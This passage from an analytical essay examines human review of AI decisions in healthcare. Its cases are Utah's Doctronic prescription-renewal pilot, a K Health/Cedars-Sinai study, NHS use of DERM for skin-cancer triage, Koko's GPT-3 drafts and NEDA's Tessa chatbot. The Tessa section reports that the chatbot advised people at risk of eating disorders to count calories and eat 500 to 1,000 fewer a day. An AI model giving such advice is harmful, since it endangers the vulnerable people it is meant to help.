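Both agreement figures depend on the information the AI collected. In its May 2026 memorandum, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy compares this information with a full health record. The prescription network that Doctronic consults shows which drugs a pharmacy dispensed. A health record may also contain recent kidney tests, blood pressure readings, or a hospital's note that it stopped a drug which still looks active in the dispensing data. A patient taking an antidepressant may have been diagnosed with bipolar disorder since the last prescription, which could make the drug a poor choice.

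The office decided not to require access to these records. It recommended that Doctronic ask patients, on their first or second visit, to share their record or take a free telehealth appointment, and note the reason if they refuse both. The office cites an estimate that 22.1% of Utah adults have no primary care provider, and a strict rule could exclude many of them.

The memorandum also argues that ordinary renewals get less scrutiny than critics assume. Covering clinicians often work through a queue of requests, paying limited attention to each patient's recent tests, and Utah pharmacists can dispense an emergency refill from the pharmacy's own file. This is a fair reply to anyone who compares the AI with an ideal doctor. But the memorandum concedes that missing information matters most in long-term illness, which is what Doctronic's patients have. The argument also weakens the case for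 requiring physician approval, because physicians who hurry through ordinary refill requests may hurry through the AI's as well.

The office also argues that Doctronic's list already leaves out drugs that require routine laboratory monitoring, but some drugs on the list evidently do need it. A few pages later in the same memorandum, the office proposes that the AI should renew the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban only with current laboratory values on file. It also wants a blood test within 30 days of the first refill for chlorthalidone, a diuretic.

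The proposed safeguards for blood thinners are more specific than anything in the original contract. Before each refill, the AI would ask about unusual bruising, blood in the urine, new painkillers and planned procedures, and any "yes" would send the case to a physician. The first fill would last 30 days, and the patient would have to see a physician at around day 90. These rules would still protect patients after human approval was no longer required, provided the patients answered accurately.

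### The medical board's call for suspension

Eleven members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) signed a letter on 20 April 2026 asking for the pilot's immediate suspension. They complained that the board had learned of the pilot only after launch. They argued that at every refill a clinician must reconsider the dose, side effects, interactions and whether the drug still works, and that patients who keep renewing without this review may stay on outdated treatment for years. They also accused the state of letting "AI or other financial motivations" override patient safety.

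The state refused the next day. In its reply, the Utah Department of Commerce denied any financial interest and said that several medical professionals had examined the pilot before launch. It also objected that the board should have drafted its letter in a public meeting. Its main argument was that a physician still approved every renewal before it reached a pharmacy, so the pilot was "already operating safely at the standard of care".

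Having a physician review each renewal before it is issued answers the board's concern only while that review remains in place. The board objected to renewals without a clinician's judgment, and the pilot is meant to test whether such renewals are acceptable. The office's decision on health records also relied partly on the fact that physicians were already reviewing every renewal. Before Doctronic moves to after-the-fact review, the state will need to defend both decisions again using evidence from the first phase. In that phase, physicians wanted more information about 9% of renewals, which supports the board's view that refills are often less routine than they look.

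Relations have since improved. Zach Boyd, who runs the AI office, told Fierce Healthcare that the office had set up a joint working group with the board. In its reply, the state had already invited board members to examine agreement and escalation rates and comment on new proposals. KPCW reports that outside evaluators will help oversee the wider set of healthcare pilots the state announced in October.

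### Still at the gate in October

In July 2026, The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that Doctronic expected to move soon to fully automated refills. It was still in the first phase when Fierce Healthcare wrote about it seven months after the launch. In October, *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026), from the Hungarian news site Origo, described a pilot in which a doctor still had to approve every recommendation.

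Doctronic therefore seems to have spent about nine months in service without moving past the human approval stage. Its agreement runs for 12 months but could be extended, since Boyd told Fierce Healthcare that regulatory relief can last from one to three years. HealthDay wrote about the pilot in November but did not mention a decision to extend it.

The long stay could have several explanations. The state may have thought 91% was too low, or it may have been waiting for the independent evaluation. Doctronic may also have had too few patients, especially once each medication group needed its own 250 prescriptions. Only the number of cases in each group would distinguish these explanations, so a public record of the pilot's progress should include it.

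The office also has little evidence yet of what patients would gain from a faster service, beyond favourable anecdotes about 24-hour access and support in several languages. Oskowitz told The Philadelphia Inquirer that, beyond faster refills, he wants AI to order tests and analyse the results so that doctors can manage thousands more patients.

### Disagreements in which the AI was right

So far the physician's decision has been the standard. *Toward the Autonomous AI Doctor* (2025), Doctronic's study of 500 telehealth consultations, shows why that can mislead. The AI reached the same diagnosis as the clinician in four out of five cases and a matching treatment plan in 99%, according to Managed Healthcare Executive's *Doctronic's AI for prescription renewals gets OK from Utah, stirs some debate* (2026). Counting every different diagnosis as an AI error would give an error rate of about 20%.

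Expert reviewers then examined the cases where the diagnoses differed. They preferred the AI's diagnosis in 36.1% of these and the clinician's in 9.3%, and judged the rest equivalent. By their judgment, the AI's diagnosis was clearly worse in about nine of the 500 consultations. But the company's scientists wrote the paper, and nobody had independently reviewed it. The experts also looked only at disagreements, so a case where the AI and the clinician made the same mistake counted as a success.

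The gap between 80% and 99% arises because many urgent-care illnesses have similar treatments. Two clinicians who disagree about which virus a patient has may both recommend rest and fluids. According to Deseret News (2026), the figure Doctronic shared with Utah's regulators was the 99.2% match in treatment plans.

A study of K Health's software is better able to detect mistakes made by both the AI and the physician. K Health supplies the AI for a virtual urgent care clinic run by Cedars-Sinai, a hospital group in Los Angeles. The AI questions the patient by chat and, when its confidence is high enough, suggests a diagnosis, prescriptions, tests or a referral. A physician then sees the patient by video and makes the decision. *Comparison of Initial Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Final Physician Recommendations* (Zeltzer, Kugler and colleagues, 2025) examined 461 visits from the summer of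 2024. Other physicians rated the recommendations of both the AI and the treating physician in every visit where the two disagreed and in a sample of those where they agreed.

The AI and the treating physician agreed in only 56.8% of visits, but the raters judged the AI's recommendations optimal in 77.1% of visits and the physicians' in 67.1%. They scored the AI higher in 20.8% of visits, the physician higher in 11.3%, and the two equal in the rest. They considered 2.8% of the AI's recommendations and 4.6% of the physicians' potentially harmful. A regulator applying Legion's pass mark would have rejected this AI, even though the raters preferred it to the physicians overall.

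The study has serious limitations. K Health paid for it, the raters knew which recommendations came from the AI, and the software had already excluded cases in which its confidence was low. Zeltzer and colleagues also couldn't tell whether the treating physicians had looked at the AI's suggestions, so the physicians may not have been reviewing them. A physician who departs from the AI's suggestion after learning something new on the video call is doing what a reviewer should do. In the 11.3% of visits where the physician did better, patients would have received a worse recommendation if the AI's suggestion had gone to them directly.

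A service that requires human approval of AI recommendations should have someone else judge the disagreements, and some of the agreements, before counting the disagreements against the AI. With 1,000 cases and 9% disagreement, this would need only 180 extra reviews if a second clinician examined all 90 disagreements and 90 random agreements. The service could then weight the results to estimate how often the AI and the first reviewer were each wrong.

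### DERM: a service that removed a human check

Doctronic has not yet shown what happens when human approval is no longer required. Some hospitals in Britain's National Health Service (NHS) have removed that requirement for skin cancer referrals. They use DERM, an AI from Skin Analytics that assesses photographs of moles and other skin lesions. When a general practitioner suspects cancer, staff photograph the lesion through a dermatoscope, a lighted magnifying lens. If DERM classifies the lesion as suspicious, the patient goes to a dermatologist; if benign, the hospital can discharge the patient.

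At first, a dermatologist looked at the photographs of patients in the benign group before the hospital discharged them. Some sites later dropped this approval step, called the "second read", but still had dermatologists review every suspicious lesion and any lesion that DERM isn't designed to assess, such as one under a nail.

The hospitals had much stronger evidence than an agreement rate. *Real-world post-deployment performance of a novel machine learning-based digital health technology* (Thomas, Hyde and colleagues, 2023) covered 14,500 cases at two NHS hospitals between July 2020 and October 2022. It compared DERM's classification with the confirmed outcome for 8,571 lesions. DERM flagged 96.0% to 97.6% of all cancers and 95.0% to 100% of melanomas, the most dangerous kind. An updated version correctly classified over 70% of benign lesions, up from less than half. Depending on the hospital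 and version, 15% to 31% of cases were eligible for discharge. Several of the researchers worked for Skin Analytics.

Suppose 600 out of 10,000 referred lesions are cancers, and DERM flags 97% of the cancers and clears 70% of the benign lesions. It would clear about 6,600 lesions, including 18 cancers. About 99.7% of the cleared lesions would be benign, even though DERM had missed 3% of the cancers. A second read by a dermatologist would catch some of those 18, but the dermatologist would also have to review thousands of benign lesions.

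While dermatologists checked every lesion that DERM cleared, a hospital could learn of a missed cancer within days. Without that second read, it learns only if the patient returns or someone matches the discharge list against later cancer diagnoses. Hospitals can reduce this problem by continuing to check a random sample and telling patients to come back if the lesion changes. In 2025 the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, which advises the NHS on new technology, recommended using DERM for three years while hospitals collect more evidence. Evidence on people with black or brown skin was especially limited.

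DERM is good evidence that a health service can remove a human check on some AI decisions in an orderly way, but most consumer health apps would struggle to copy this process. DERM does one task, using photographs that trained staff take in a standard way, and a biopsy can show whether a suspicious lesion is cancer. A diet app relies on whatever its users type, and no lab test can show whether a meal plan was right. An app's closest equivalent would be a narrow task with a measurable result, such as adjusting a calorie target and then checking the user's weight.

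### Koko's AI-drafted peer support

In an earlier case, the people approving the AI's drafts had no clinical training. Koko is a non-profit service where distressed users receive short messages of support from other users. In late 2022 it let these helpers use GPT-3, an early large language model, to draft replies, which they could send, edit or discard. Koko's co-founder, Rob Morris, announced the results on Twitter in January 2023. The trial had covered about 30,000 messages to some 4,000 people.

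Recipients rated the AI-assisted messages significantly higher than those helpers wrote alone, and response times halved to well under a minute. Koko withdrew the feature despite these results, though a company that judged its AI by ratings and speed might have dropped the human step instead. Morris called simulated empathy "weird, empty" and explained that the messages stopped working once people learned that a machine had helped write them.

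Morris's announcement caused an outcry over whether the recipients had properly consented. He replied that helpers had chosen to use the tool and that the messages disclosed the AI's part in them. The trial provides little evidence about human review, because Koko published no count of the drafts helpers rejected or the harmful drafts they sent. Replying in well under a minute also left helpers little time to read a stranger's account of a crisis and check the draft against it.

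### Harms that never reach the record

About three months into the Utah pilot, neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. An outside security test found potential vulnerabilities to deliberate misuse, though the office thought the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely.

A lack of reports is weak evidence of safety, because someone has to connect the harm with the service before they can report it. Suppose a patient renews a blood thinner through an app and has a stomach bleed three weeks later. The emergency department treats the bleed and may never ask who renewed the prescription. The patient may not suspect the drug, since they had taken it for years. A small pilot could also easily have no such cases by chance.

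A lack of reported problems can be weak evidence that a chatbot is safe. The National Eating Disorders Association, a charity in the United States, offered a chatbot called Tessa to help prevent eating disorders, and no human approved its replies. In May 2023, Sharon Maxwell, an activist who had recovered from an eating disorder, tried Tessa and published its advice, which included counting calories and eating 500 to 1,000 fewer a day. That advice was dangerous for Tessa's intended users. The charity took the chatbot down within days. Its chief executive, Liz Thompson, said that more than 2,500 people had used Tessa and that the charity had not seen such replies before.

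Psychologists originally wrote Tessa's answers in advance, and researchers tested that version in a trial. The company that ran the chatbot later added generative AI in an upgrade, so users were no longer getting the version that had been tested. Nobody at the charity was reading enough conversations to notice. If the bad advice was common, reading even a small random sample might have revealed the problem before Maxwell did.

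Doctronic's record also can't show what would have happened to the patients whose renewals physicians doubted and held back, and more reports would not change that. Perhaps most of the missing laboratory results would have been normal, and the physicians' caution only delayed the medicine. Doctronic could partly answer this by recording how each request for more information ended. The AI's 91% would look much better if the results changed the decision in one case out of 50 than if they changed it in one out of three.

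Other answers have to come from patients. A service can contact a random group a month after each renewal and ask about new symptoms, hospital visits and changes to their medicines. The people who don't reply may be the ones who became ill, so it would be better to match renewals with hospital and pharmacy records if patients agree. The service would also need to compare these patients with similar ones who renewed through their own doctors, because some people on blood thinners will have bleeding no matter who renews the prescription.
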